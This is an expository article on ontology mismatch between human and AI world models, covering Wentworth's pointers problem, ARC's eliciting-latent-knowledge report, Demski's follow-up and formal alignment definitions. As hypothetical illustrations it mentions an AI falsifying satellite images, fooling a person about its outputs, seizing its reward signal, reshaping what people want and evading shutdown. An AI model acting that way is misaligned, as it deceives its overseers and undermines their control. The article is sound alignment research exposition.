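# Ontology mismatch between human and AI world models in defining alignment

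## Two models of the world and one set of values

An ontology mismatch is a difference between the variables a person uses to understand the world and those an AI system uses to predict it. This matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to build AI systems that act on people's values, because people state their values in their own variables, such as whether a forest survives or a stranger is happy. An AI may predict the world very well with a model that has no variable for forests or happiness. The instruction "bring about what this person values" then has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the two sets of variables correspond.

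Deforestation forecasting is one example. Analysts have usually predicted which land will lose its trees by mapping the causes: roads, economic indicators, and how a government enforces its policies. *Forecasting the future of forests with AI* (Purves and Stanton, 2025) describes a neural network from Google that receives only satellite data and matches or exceeds the accuracy of the older methods. Its most useful input was the simplest, a record of which pixels had already lost their forest and in which year. A version given only this record did about as well as versions given the full imagery. An analyst explaining why a certain valley is at risk may well cite a new road, but the network has no input for roads. Its accuracy doesn't show whether it reconstructs something like roads from the pattern of past clearings or only follows the moving edge between cleared land and standing trees.

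### The basic terms

Suppose a conservation agency puts an AI in charge of protecting a forest by deciding where rangers go. The agency is the *principal*, the person or group whose values the AI should serve. The AI is the *agent*, the system that acts on the principal's behalf. Each has a *world model*, an internal model for predicting what will happen. The agency's staff use theirs when they expect a new road to bring loggers. An *ontology* is the set of variables and categories that a world model uses. In the deforestation example, one ontology contains roads and law enforcement, and the other contains pixels and the year each one lost its trees.

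An *observable* is a variable whose value the person or the AI sees directly, such as the brightness of a pixel. A *latent variable* is one that a model infers rather than observes, such as another person's happiness. Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that even trees, rocks and cars are latent variables, because human eyes receive photons and people infer the objects from them.

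Statisticians have long warned against taking such variables too seriously. In a 1984 passage quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), Brian Everitt wrote that these variables "will never be anything beyond what has been specified in the model". This is sound advice for someone naming the factors behind a set of test scores, but it fits poorly with how people value things. Someone who wants a stranger to be happy wants the stranger's life to go well, and would not be satisfied by a favourable number in a model.

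In decision theory, a *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, such as 100 for a healthy stand of trees and 0 for a diseased one. The outcomes it can score make up its *outcome space*, here just "healthy" and "diseased". *Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability, so a stand with a 90% chance of being healthy has an expected utility of 90. In the standard theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

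### Inferring what nobody sees

A *Bayes net* is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. For example, a net could have three variables: *D*, whether a stand of trees is diseased; *S*, whether a satellite image shows brown foliage; and *R*, whether a ranger reports holes in the bark.

*S* ← *D* → *R*

Disease affects both the image and the report, and the missing arrow between *S* and *R* means that they have no other connection. Once the ranger's office knows whether the stand is diseased, the image tells it nothing further about what the report will contain. The diagram is shorthand for an equation:

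P(*D*, *S*, *R*) = P(*D*) × P(*S* | *D*) × P(*R* | *D*)

Here P(*S* | *D*) is the probability of *S* given *D*. The following numbers are invented. One stand in ten is diseased. A diseased stand looks brown 80% of the time, and a healthy one looks brown 20% of the time, for example because of drought. The ranger reports holes in 90% of diseased stands and, by mistake, in 10% of healthy ones.

The office can see *S* and *R* but never *D*, so it has to infer *D*. The probability of disease and a brown image is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability of health and a brown image is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. When the image comes back brown, the probability of disease is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If the ranger then reports holes, the two figures become 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 and 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018, and the probability of disease rises to 80%.

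At that point the expected utility of doing nothing is 20. Suppose a treatment cures half of all diseased stands and costs the equivalent of 10 points of utility. It would raise the chance of a healthy stand to 60% and the expected utility to 60 − 10 = 50, so the agency should treat.

A second net can make the same predictions about everything the office sees. It has two nodes and one arrow, from *S* to *R*. The image is brown with probability 26%, and the ranger reports holes with probability 9/26 (about 35%) after a brown image and 9/74 (about 12%) after a green one. Multiplied out, these numbers give each combination of image and report the same probability as in the first net. For example, the probability of brown foliage together with bark holes is 9% in both. But the second net has no variable for disease, which is the input to the agency's utility function. An AI that used the second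 net could predict images and reports as well as one that used the first, but it would have nothing to apply the agency's scores to.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) connect this indeterminacy with the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularised the idea that models with identical testable predictions can have radically different insides. In practice, the indeterminacy is limited. With ten separate symptoms of disease instead of two, the net with a disease variable needs 21 numbers, while a net that links the symptoms directly to one another may need 1,023. Training that favours compact models will therefore often produce something that works like *D*, though it may not match what the ranger means by disease.

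Researchers have seen trained networks settle on different variables for the same events. A clear example is the motion of planets, which Johannes Kepler described with ellipses and Isaac Newton later explained with forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its outputs followed a law that made no physical sense.

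Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, then found that changing how many past positions a transformer saw could steer it towards Kepler's description, based on the ellipse, or Newton's, based on forces. They used a simple linear formula to estimate each quantity from the network's internal activity and scored the fit from 0 to 1. A network that saw 100 past positions scored 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse and about 0.9 for the forces, while one that saw only two scored about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the forces. The network that saw 100 positions also made better predictions, so selecting for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's variables, which is a problem for anyone whose goal is defined in terms of forces. The mismatch was partial, however, since a score of 0.9 means that much of the information about the other description was still there.

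### Disagreements of other kinds

People can disagree about the world even when their ontologies match. If one ranger gives a stand of trees an 80% chance of being diseased and another gives it 30%, they disagree about a fact that both describe in the same terms. A laboratory test of the bark would settle the disagreement because both already know what the result would mean.

People can also disagree about what is good while agreeing on the facts. A timber company and a conservation trust may accept the same map of every tree in a forest and still rank the forest's possible futures in opposite orders. More data will not reconcile them, but each can state exactly what the other wants. An ontology mismatch comes before disputes about either facts or values. It can arise even between a principal and an agent with no conflict of interest, when the agent's model has no ready way to represent what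 the principal is asking for.

Real disputes often mix the types. In European forest policy, a "primary" forest must show no clearly visible sign of human activity, while an "old-growth" forest may show minimal signs of past disturbance if its natural structures and processes remain largely intact. A stand with a few weathered stumps could therefore count as old-growth but not primary. Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, compared four earlier maps of old-growth or similar forest in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains. The maps' estimates of its extent ranged from 20,865 to 64,146 hectares. Some of that gap is error that fieldwork could correct, but some probably comes from mapmakers counting different things, which fieldwork can't resolve. Humans may therefore not have a single, settled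 ontology to compare with an AI's.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A *translation map*, written φ, is a function from the states of one model to the states of another. It may be probabilistic, assigning each state of the first model a probability distribution over the states of the second. How hard φ is to find depends on how the two models differ.

One model may simply be more detailed than the other. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI guarding a diamond. The owner's model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "out of the country". The AI's model has a variable for every point (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. Here φ is easy to state. It searches the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the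 owner's places contains that point. This discards the detail in the AI's model that the owner doesn't need.

The translation is harder when the AI's model is the coarser one. Most existing forest maps record "tree cover". Neumann and Stanton (2025) explain in *Separating natural forests from other tree cover with AI* that this treats the felling of a short-term plantation and the loss of an irreplaceable natural forest as the same event. If a model's only variable were tree cover, φ could at best give a probability that the trees were natural forest. The remedy in this case was to go back to the observables, the satellite data. Neumann and Stanton describe a network that follows each patch of land through the seasons of a year and identifies natural forest with 92.2% accuracy, so the data already contained the distinction.

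In the second kind of mismatch, the two sets of categories cut across each other, so neither is a more detailed version of the other. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, studied "embeddings", lists of numbers in which an AI model summarises a year of satellite observations for each ten-metre square of land. On a tile of Iowa farmland, 93% of the squares with the lowest 2% of values for one of those numbers were corn, while 68% of the squares with the highest 2% were developed land. No human category has corn at one end and buildings at the other. But when Young and Keshav re-expressed each list as a combination of a few learned features, one feature matched corn, which covered 91% of the squares where that feature was active. Anyone who reports a mismatch therefore has to say which variables they compared, because two models may cut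 across each other in their raw variables and still match rather well after a change of description.

In the third kind of mismatch, a variable in one model has no counterpart in the other. Young and Keshav found that the embeddings encoded how severe a disturbance was but did not distinguish between causes that left the same surface behind. Storm damage, bark-beetle damage and logging all remove the canopy abruptly, and they activated largely the same features. An agency that accepts storms as part of nature but wants to stop loggers needs to know the cause, which is the missing variable. In this case, at least, a ranger could find it by visiting the site.

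Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If ghosts do not exist, their happiness is missing from the world as well as from the AI's model, so better sensors will not help. Few people would mind an AI that ignored ghosts, but some of the things people value more seriously may also rest on a mistaken picture of the world.

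These kinds of mismatch are simplifications, and a large model could show all of them at once. Christiano and colleagues were most concerned about "messy" mismatches, in which an AI's ontology is neither higher-level nor lower-level than the human one and may not even look like a set of concepts to a person.

### A short chronology

- **2011.** Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described what happens when an agent replaces its world model and its utility function has no clear meaning in the new one, and proposed a way to compute a translation map.
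- **2015.** Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, posed the diamond-maximizer problem: how to specify an AI that makes as much diamond as possible when nobody knows in advance how it will represent diamond.
- **2020.** Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* asked what, in the world or in another model, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model.
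- **2021.** ARC's report turned the matter into a training problem, that of getting an AI to answer questions in human terms from what its own model contains.
- **2025.** Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem stating when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's, whatever latent variables the other agent uses to make the same predictions.

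## Human values as functions of unobserved variables

An ontology mismatch causes trouble even for an AI that serves a perfectly rational person. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth models the human as having a consistent utility function and faultless probabilistic reasoning, which rules out human irrationality as the cause. The trouble arises because most inputs to the utility function are latent variables, which are part of the model of whoever infers them.

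### Wentworth's model of a person

The person's world model is a Bayes net in which the arrows stand for causes. Call all its variables together *X* and the person's utility function *u*. The person chooses the action that gives the highest value of

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*action*)]

E is the expected value, and "do" means that the person brings the action about rather than learning that it happened. A ranger who comes across a treatment crew in a stand of trees has some evidence that the stand is diseased, but a ranger who sends a crew to a stand picked at random learns nothing about the trees by doing so.

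The person never works out most of *X*. Programmers can use a technique called lazy evaluation to store an endless list in little memory, keeping only the rule that generates the list and computing entries when they are needed. Wentworth thinks that people's world models work in much the same way. Suppose that *u* is a sum of terms, *f*(*X*₁) + *f*(*X*₂) + *f*(*X*₃) + ..., and that a decision affects only *X*₃. The person can then compare *f*(*X*₃) under each option and ignore the other terms. Someone can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger.

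Some of these values stay unknown even in hindsight. In a later review of the post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the engraver leaves a name off, the customer may never find out, but still hasn't got what they paid for. The formula allows for this because the person can calculate E[*u*(*X*)] even though *u*(*X*) depends on facts they may never learn.

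The function *u* takes as its input high-level things such as trees and other people, which appear in the person's model and may or may not exist outside it. The input can't be a complete physical description of the world, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. Nor can it be the person's own estimates, because an AI could then succeed by fooling the person. Wentworth says that talking of the world itself satisfying someone's values is a "type error", a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

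The pointers problem is to specify which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. The name comes from the fact that a person's latent variables seem to that person to point at real objects. Some, such as the concept of a perpetual motion machine, point at nothing. But "tree" points at a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and examining one tree tells an observer something about the next. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a radically different model could recognise that pattern, an intuition he tries to make exact in his later work on natural latents.

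### Pictures, actions and ghosts

Suppose an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one of these worlds, a genocide is happening in a country that few people follow. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. Any pictures that do show mass graves will probably be of news broadcasts. The person ranks worlds with those pictures low, and the AI may conclude that people want genocides to go unreported.

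Wentworth attributes this to the AI optimising the person's estimate, E[*u*(*X*)], instead of *u*(*X*) itself. He adds that this diagnosis already assumes a solution to the pointers problem, since an estimate can only be wrong if there is a real value for it to differ from.

Instead of using pictures, the AI could describe its possible actions for the person to rank directly. The quantity to maximise is then E[*u*(*X*) | do(*AI's action*)], calculated with the person's model because *u* is defined only there. This would work for someone with unlimited computing power and an accurate model that could represent each of the AI's actions. Real people have limited computing power and inaccurate models that cannot represent every action. A premodern person's model, for example, might have had no way to represent a programme of genetic engineering.

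Accuracy is also hard to determine, because the model has to be right about latent variables, while people normally test a model by how well it predicts what they see. The two forest nets described earlier would score the same on every such test, though only one of them has a variable for disease.

The case of the ghosts is worse because the person's own model is mistaken, and engineers can improve an AI's model but can't choose the human's. Wentworth ends with a dilemma. An AI that uses the person's model may predict badly, but a better model may not contain the variables that *u* takes as inputs. A modern doctor would face the same problem with a patient from the year 1500 who wanted their four humours in balance. A doctor who adopted the patient's model would prescribe leeches, while one who kept to modern physiology would find no humours to balance. Most people would say that the patient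 really wanted to be healthy, which is surely right, but that answer can't be derived from the formula.

### Why choices can't reveal what someone values

It is hard to infer people's values from their behavior alone, without their concepts, because a choice carries little information. If someone with a dollar to give away picks the third of ten people, an observer learns that the giver ranks that person first, but not how they rank the other nine. And if someone can't affect the life of a prisoner in North Korea, their choices carry no information about how much they value that prisoner's happiness. This weakens the argument, made by one commenter on *The Pointers Problem*, that people who say they value the happiness of distant strangers show by their actions that they mostly don't.

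Choices fall short even for things the person can affect. The comments under the post contain a short proof. Divide the variables in *X* into observations, actions and latent variables, and define a new utility function that scores only what the person sees, *o*, and what the person does, *a*:

*u*′(*o*, *a*) = E[*u*(*X*) | *O* = *o*, do(*a*)]

The function *u*′ averages *u* over the latent variables, weighting each possibility by how likely the person thinks it is. The person already compares actions by this average, so someone who cared only about *u*′, and not about anything hidden, would always make the same choices as that person.

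In the forest example, suppose the rates of disease and brown foliage are the same as before. A healthy stand is worth 100 points, and a treatment that cures half of the diseased stands subtracts 10 points. Ana, a ranger who cares about the trees, has to decide whether to use the treatment based only on the satellite image.

After a brown image, the probability of disease is 30.8%, so leaving the stand alone has an expected utility of 69.2. Treatment halves the probability of disease to 15.4%, for an expected utility of 84.6 − 10 = 74.6, so Ana treats the stand. After a green image, the probability of disease is 0.02 / 0.74, or 2.7%. Leaving the stand alone has an expected utility of 97.3, and treating it has an expected utility of 98.6 − 10 = 88.6, so Ana leaves it alone.

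| Image | Action | *u*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | Treat | 74.6 |
| Brown | Leave | 69.2 |
| Green | Treat | 88.6 |
| Green | Leave | 97.3 |

A second ranger, Ben, likes certain combinations of image and action, by the amounts in the table, and doesn't care about trees. Like the first ranger, he treats after a brown image and leaves the trees alone after a green one, so no record of their decisions, however long, will show which ranger is which. Offering them more options doesn't help, because the same averaging can fill in a new row of Ben's table for each one.

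The difference between Ana's and Ben's values appears when an AI starts to help. Suppose the AI runs a laboratory test and discovers that a stand with a green image is diseased. For Ana, leaving the stand is now worth 0 and treating it is worth 50 − 10 = 40, so the AI should treat it. For Ben, the image is still green, so the AI should leave the stand to die. Or suppose the AI can replace every brown image with a green one before the office sees it. The office would then never treat anything. Ben's average score would rise from 91.4 to 97.3, while Ana's would fall from 91.4 to 90. An AI that mistook Ana's values for Ben's would harm her exactly in the cases where it knew more than she did or could do things she couldn't.

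The proof covers only choices, and an observer might also consider other things, such as simplicity. Ana looks simpler than Ben. Her preferences take three numbers and his take four, and with ten yes-or-no symptoms in place of one image, his table would need 2,048 rows. But preferring simplicity is not reliable in general. Abram Demski, whose earlier posts named the pointers problem, cites a result by Stuart Armstrong in a January 2021 follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. Armstrong's result is that even a learner that prefers simple explanations can easily arrive at exactly the wrong values, such as the person's utility function with its sign reversed.

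Demski also points out that the classical theorems need a lot of data. Leonard Savage's theorem recovers a utility function from a person's choices, but it requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including many that make no sense. Armstrong's own response was that the AI needs assumptions about people from the start. This is plausible, since people presumably rely on such assumptions to read each other's wishes, and they do so fairly well. But people also largely share an ontology with each other, and an AI might not share it with them.

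### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more optimistic possibility in the comments. An advanced AI will probably understand very well what people mean by their words, and even what a wiser version of them would want the words to refer to. If so, a person can find the right variables in the AI's model just by describing them in English.

Wentworth replied that the AI has to do what people mean, not just understand it. He imagined an AI trained to maximise how often someone presses a button. The person promises to press it in return for a fusion power generator design. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still hand over a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing it.

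Ngo answered that this was a different problem. The post had defined the pointers problem as finding the corresponding variables, and using English would solve that. The remaining "motivation problem" was getting the AI to care about those variables once someone had found them, which is very different from the difficulty of helping a child who believes in ghosts. An alien might talk with a human until both agreed on exactly what happiness is, and still not care whether any human was happy.

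Ngo also worried that if a pointer had to be enough to make an AI act, it would look different for every AI. An obedient alien would need only an English phrase, one that learned from rewards would need labelled examples, and one whose values only surgery could change would need someone to identify the right neurons.

Wentworth saw the same problem in these cases. The phrase has to cover everything the alien wouldn't guess, the examples have to reward only the intended thing, and the surgeon has to find the right neurons. A matching variable inside the AI makes a pointer possible, but people still have to know which variable it is. He defined the pointers problem as specifying what one means well enough that an AI could follow the specification, and he treated getting the AI to follow it as a separate problem.

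Other commenters doubted Ngo's premise. One suggested that an AI's concept of a fusion generator might contain only the most efficient physics, while a person's includes the safety guidelines. Physicists of different eras have likewise used the word "gravity" for rather different things. Another commenter distinguished two abilities that can both look like understanding. An AI might match each human term to something in its own model that refers to the same things in the world, or it might only be very good at predicting what people will say and do when they use the term.

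Ngo seems right that a missing concept and a missing motive are different failures and call for different remedies. But his approach relies on an AI meaning what people mean by English words, and fluent conversation mostly shows that it can predict what people say. An AI could do the second without the first, since the forest net with no variable for disease predicts the ranger's reports as well as the other net does. The fluency of today's language models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they mean by "diseased" what a ranger means.

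### Whether people have one model to point to

A different objection, from one commenter, is that real people, unlike Wentworth's ideal person, have no unique set of values or model of the world. The commenter compared human values to fractions that approximate pi. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more precise, but neither is the one correct approximation, and which to use depends on the purpose. On this view, people could only ask an AI to model them in some reasonable way and satisfy the values in that model.

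The reply gave the example of a robot with a utility function written into its code. At the level of atoms the robot has no goals, and an engineer who described it as a circuit might attribute different goals to it than one who read its software. Yet "the utility function that its programmer wrote" still refers to one definite thing. The example shows that a system can have a definite goal even if it can be described at several levels. It doesn't show that humans have such a goal, since nobody wrote a utility function into them. If humans don't have one, the pointers problem remains, and the AI must also choose among several reasonable descriptions of a person.

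Another reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* thought the question was important but not very new. De Blanc had already posed it for an agent that replaces its own ontology. Wentworth's problem has the same structure, except that the two ontologies belong to a person and an AI instead of to one agent before and after the change. Wentworth argued that the post was valuable because it made the problem mathematically precise using only standard decision theory.

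Going from one agent to two adds a difficulty. An agent that replaces its own model may be able to inspect both the old and new versions, but an AI that serves a person sees mainly the person's behaviour, so it can't tell Ana from Ben.

The same reviewer's more constructive criticism was that people learn. A person holds more a *prior*, a spread of probability over many possible models, than one fixed model, and *u* has to apply to all of them. In the reviewer's sketch of how this could work, the person has a basic model that gives each state a reward *r*. Every more detailed hypothesis has a map, ι, from its own states *s* to the basic ones, and its reward is *r*(ι(*s*)). A ranger unsure whether a fungus or a beetle is killing the trees could consider both hypotheses, each with its own rule for which detailed states count as "diseased".

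This eases the first half of Wentworth's dilemma. If the AI starts from the person's prior, as Demski had recommended, it can learn to make better predictions while still describing the world in the person's terms. The reviewer noted that an AI with the person's prior and goals might seem to have no advantage over the person. The proposed answer is that the AI receives different observations, including the results of computations the person could never run. But the basic model never changes in this scheme. It can be loose enough to fit many possible worlds, though a discovery that fit none of them would bring back the whole problem.

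### Goodhart's law, ontology mismatch and wireheading

The hidden genocide resembles two better-known problems in alignment, and Demski wrote *Clarifications/Variations* partly to distinguish them. He uses Goodhart's law to mean that an approximation of someone's values is almost never good enough once an AI optimises it hard. He treats this as a background assumption. It explains why a small error in a pointer could be disastrous, but it applies equally when the AI and the person share every concept. For example, if a forestry office rewarded its staff for green satellite images, they might paint the ground green, even if everyone agreed on what a tree is.

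The genocide case also involves a limit on human judgement. People can't examine whole worlds, so even an AI with a perfect model of a person's opinions could find options that look good to that person but aren't. Demski uses the term "amplified values" for the problem of defining a better evaluation. He thinks Wentworth's post involves both this problem and ontology mismatch, but is mainly about the latter.

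His example of a mismatch is depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep. Many psychologists think it is a cluster of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose some people could understand only the first model, and an AI used the second and had no variable for depression. The AI's more detailed knowledge ought to help it serve them better. But it would fail them if it just tried to convince them that depression had gone, and it would waste its knowledge if it fell back on their cruder model.

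Wentworth's remedy is to translate between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski thinks this is almost right, but a good translation may not exist, and in that case he wants the AI to fail gracefully rather than act on the least bad one. He starts from the person's beliefs. Someone who believes in depression can also form beliefs about who is good at detecting it, and may trust a brilliant psychiatrist's judgement over their own.

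By the same standard, an AI tracks depression if the person believes that its estimates rise and fall with actual depression. Agreement with the person's estimates would be the wrong test, since the AI could achieve that by deception. This standard avoids having to match the two models variable by variable, but it depends heavily on whether the person is right to trust the AI. Demski also mentions a looser standard, "policy approval", under which the AI follows a policy that people expect to turn out well.

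Demski also reworks the ghost example, because several readers had seen no difficulty in it. They reasoned that a person can want ghosts to be happy if there are any, and there aren't. In the new version, the members of a society justify honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives by saying that these keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep all these values and drop the explanation, or keep only pleasures that never depended on it, such as beauty and dancing. They might also try to work out which values the belief in ghosts had distorted.

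If a person's beliefs already determine how they would react, an AI could in principle learn that too. The hard case is when the person doesn't trust their own reaction and would want to think it over first. A commenter on the follow-up objected that few of a real person's values depend on a ghost variable, so most of them, such as protecting one's family, would be unaffected. This objection is fair for ghosts, but it would be less reassuring if happiness or personal identity turned out to have the same problem.

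*Wireheading* is when an AI seizes control of its own reward signal. Demski considers this the easy version of the problem because designers can have the AI score each plan with its utility function before acting, rather than rely on the reward it later receives. A plan to seize the signal then gets no extra score. In the hard version, the AI changes what people want into something easier to provide. He treats this as mostly independent of ontology mismatch, although a poor translation might increase the AI's incentive to do it. An AI with a flawless translation of "healthy forest" could still find it easier to persuade the agency to want a car park.

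## What formal definitions of alignment assume about outcomes

Most formal definitions of alignment give the principal and the agent utility functions over a single set of outcomes. A theorist can then compare the two by subtracting one party's utility for an outcome from the other's, or by checking whether both parties rank every outcome in the same order. But both functions have to accept the same inputs, and in practice those inputs come from somebody's world model. Researchers have built definitions of this kind in decision theory, the theory of agreement, robotics and causal modelling, and each relies on the shared set at a different step.

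### Delegating every decision

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) asks when a person (the principal) should let an AI (the agent) decide for them. Its set-up comes from Leonard Savage. Ω is the set of possible states of the world, *C* is the set of possible consequences, and an *act* is a function from Ω to *C*. Planting saplings, for example, leads to "forest" in states with enough rain and to "no forest" in states with a drought. The principal's utility function *u* and the agent's utility function *v* both assign a number to each member of *C*. The principal evaluates an act *a* with the composite function *u*∘*a*, which gives the utility of *a*'s consequence in each state, and the agent uses *v*∘*a*.

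The principal has probabilities for the states but isn't sure what the agent believes or wants. Given a menu *M* of acts, the agent makes the choice *B*(*M*) that has the highest expected utility by its own beliefs and values. Write Eᴾ for an average that uses the principal's probabilities and Eᴬ for one that uses the agent's. The principal "values" the agent if, for every menu *M* and every act *a* on it,

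Eᴾ[*u*(*B*(*M*))] ≥ Eᴾ[*u*(*a*)]

In other words, the principal never expects to lose by delegating. Herrmann and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 gives the exact condition for this. Let *k* be the fact that the agent has some particular set of beliefs and values. Then for every possible *k* and any two acts *a* and *b*,

if Eᴾ[*u*(*a*) | *k*] > Eᴾ[*u*(*b*) | *k*], then Eᴬ[*v*(*a*)] > Eᴬ[*v*(*b*)]

where Eᴬ and *v* are the agent's expectations and utilities according to *k*. Once the principal has learned what drives the agent, the agent must share all of the principal's strict preferences. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating every decision takes nearly perfect alignment, while delegating one type of decision can make sense with much less.

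The proof needs the common set *C* in two places. Suppose the agent would choose *b* where the informed principal would choose *a*. The proof constructs two new acts. In the states where *k* is true, one matches *a* and the other matches *b*, and in all other states the two are identical. If the agent is offered only these two acts, it takes the one based on *b*, and the principal loses by delegating. This works only if *u* and *v* can both score both acts.

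In the next step of the proof, the two parties bet on events for one of two prizes, *c*₁ and *c*₂, and both prefer *c*₁. Each party will therefore pick the bet that gives *c*₁ on the event it thinks is more likely, so its choices reveal its probabilities. But if *c*₁ is "forest" and the agent's model has no such consequence, the agent's choice between the bets reveals nothing about its beliefs.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get 0. Bob knows more than Alice because he learns one value that isn't in the box, but his utility from opening it is Alice's payoff plus 4 or minus 3, with equal probability. Alice should keep the decision, because she would earn 2 on average by always opening the box and about 1.92 by delegating to Bob. The example can define Bob's utility by adding to or subtracting from Alice's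 payoff only because both of them are evaluating sums of money.

### Agreeing by exchanging messages

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, lets the human and the AI start with different beliefs and asks how many messages they must exchange before they agree. Each task has a finite set of states *S* and a function *f* that gives every state a score from 0 to 1. Alice, the human, and Rob, the robot, have different prior probabilities over *S*. Each also has a partition of *S*, which groups together the states that they can't tell apart. They agree on a task if

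P( | Eᴴ[*f* | Πᴴ] − Eᴿ[*f* | Πᴿ] | ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

Πᴴ is the set of states that Alice still considers possible after the last message, and Πᴿ is Rob's. For every task, their estimates of *f* must lie within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ.

For one task and two parties, Nayebi proves that on the order of *D* + 1/(ε²δ²) messages are enough to reach agreement, where *D* is the number of states. The *D* term arises because the parties start with different priors. Scott Aaronson had shown earlier that parties with a common prior can agree after a number of messages that doesn't depend on *D*.

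The result has no term for the added difficulty of Alice and Rob having different states, because the procedure can't run without a common *S*. When Alice sends a message, Rob keeps only those of his remaining states in which she would have sent it. To do this, he has to look up each of his own states in Alice's partition. A later step builds a common prior from the nonempty overlaps between Alice's groups and Rob's. If Alice's states are "forest" and "no forest", and Rob's are "old woodland", "plantation" and "bare land", then no state belongs to both sets, so every overlap is empty and the procedure has nothing to assign probabilities to. The agreement condition compares only two numbers, so Alice and Rob could satisfy it by accident while estimating different things.

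### Assisting someone with a hidden goal

In an assistance game, a robot helps a human without knowing in advance what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game as a tuple:

⟨*S*, {*A*ᴴ, *A*ᴿ}, *T*, {Θ, *R*}, *P*₀, γ⟩

*S* is a set of world states, and *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ are the actions available to the human and the robot. *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. The reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) depends on θ, a parameter in the set Θ. Only the human observes θ. *P*₀ is the prior over the first state and θ, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Both players receive the same reward, so the robot does best by learning θ and acting on it.

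In one of the paper's examples, the reward for making *p* paperclips and *q* staples is θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*. The human first makes two items, which gives the robot some evidence about θ. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It should make 50 of each if its average estimate of θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise 90 of whichever item the human seems to prefer. The robot knows what a paperclip is and is uncertain only about how many staples one is worth.

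Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute misalignment in AI wholly to the human knowing the correct reward function when the robot doesn't. This is true in their game, where both players observe the current state *s*. The robot chooses an action by averaging the reward *R* over the possible values of its unknown parameters θ while holding *s* fixed. But if the robot's model has no states of the kind that *R* takes as input, the robot can't compute this average.

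Later researchers have made the game harder without changing this. *AssistanceZero* (2025) increases the number of possible values of θ to about 10⁴⁰⁰, where earlier studies mostly had ten or fewer. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let only the human see the state, while the assistant sees only the human's actions. But the two still share a reward function, and the paper measures the assistant against the best joint plan for mapping hidden states to pairs of actions. The assistant doesn't know the value of a variable, but in an ontology mismatch its world model may not include that variable at all.

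A large Θ could in principle account for some mismatches. If *S* contains the AI's fine-grained states, θ can record which of them the human counts as forest. But the definition assumes that the human observes θ, so the human would need a settled view on every state in the AI's model, including many they have never thought about and couldn't recognise.

### The human's utility as part of a diagram

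A *causal influence diagram* adds decisions and goals to the kind of diagram used for Bayes nets. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines it as a directed graph without cycles that has three types of node. Structure nodes represent facts about the world, decision nodes represent choices, and utility nodes, which have no outgoing arrows, represent goals.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use these diagrams to define when an AI leaves a person in control. In their "shutdown problem", a path of arrows runs from the AI's first decision to the human's request, then to the AI's second decision, to whether the AI shuts down, and finally to the human's utility *U*. With 0 as the neutral level of utility, the AI's policy is "beneficial" if E[*U*] ≥ 0. The policy is "shutdown aligned" if, for everything *o* that the human might observe before making the request,

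E[*U* | *o*] < E[*U*₀ | *o*] implies P(shutdown | *o*) = 1

Here *U*₀ is the utility the human would get if the AI shut down. The AI must therefore stop whenever stopping would be better for the human, judging by what the human can see.

A formula computes *U* from the nodes with arrows into it, so those nodes must be in the same diagram as the AI's decisions. If one of them is "forest" and the AI's causal model has no such node, the AI can't evaluate either condition, even if it is willing to comply. Carey and Everitt acknowledge a related difficulty. Some of the conditions in their strongest guarantee contain the human's true utility function, and an AI with access to that function could simply maximise it. They also note that an AI needs the concept of shutdown to obey a shutdown request. Turning the system off may achieve little if it has already passed its work to other agents. An ontology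 mismatch can therefore affect instructions as well as values.

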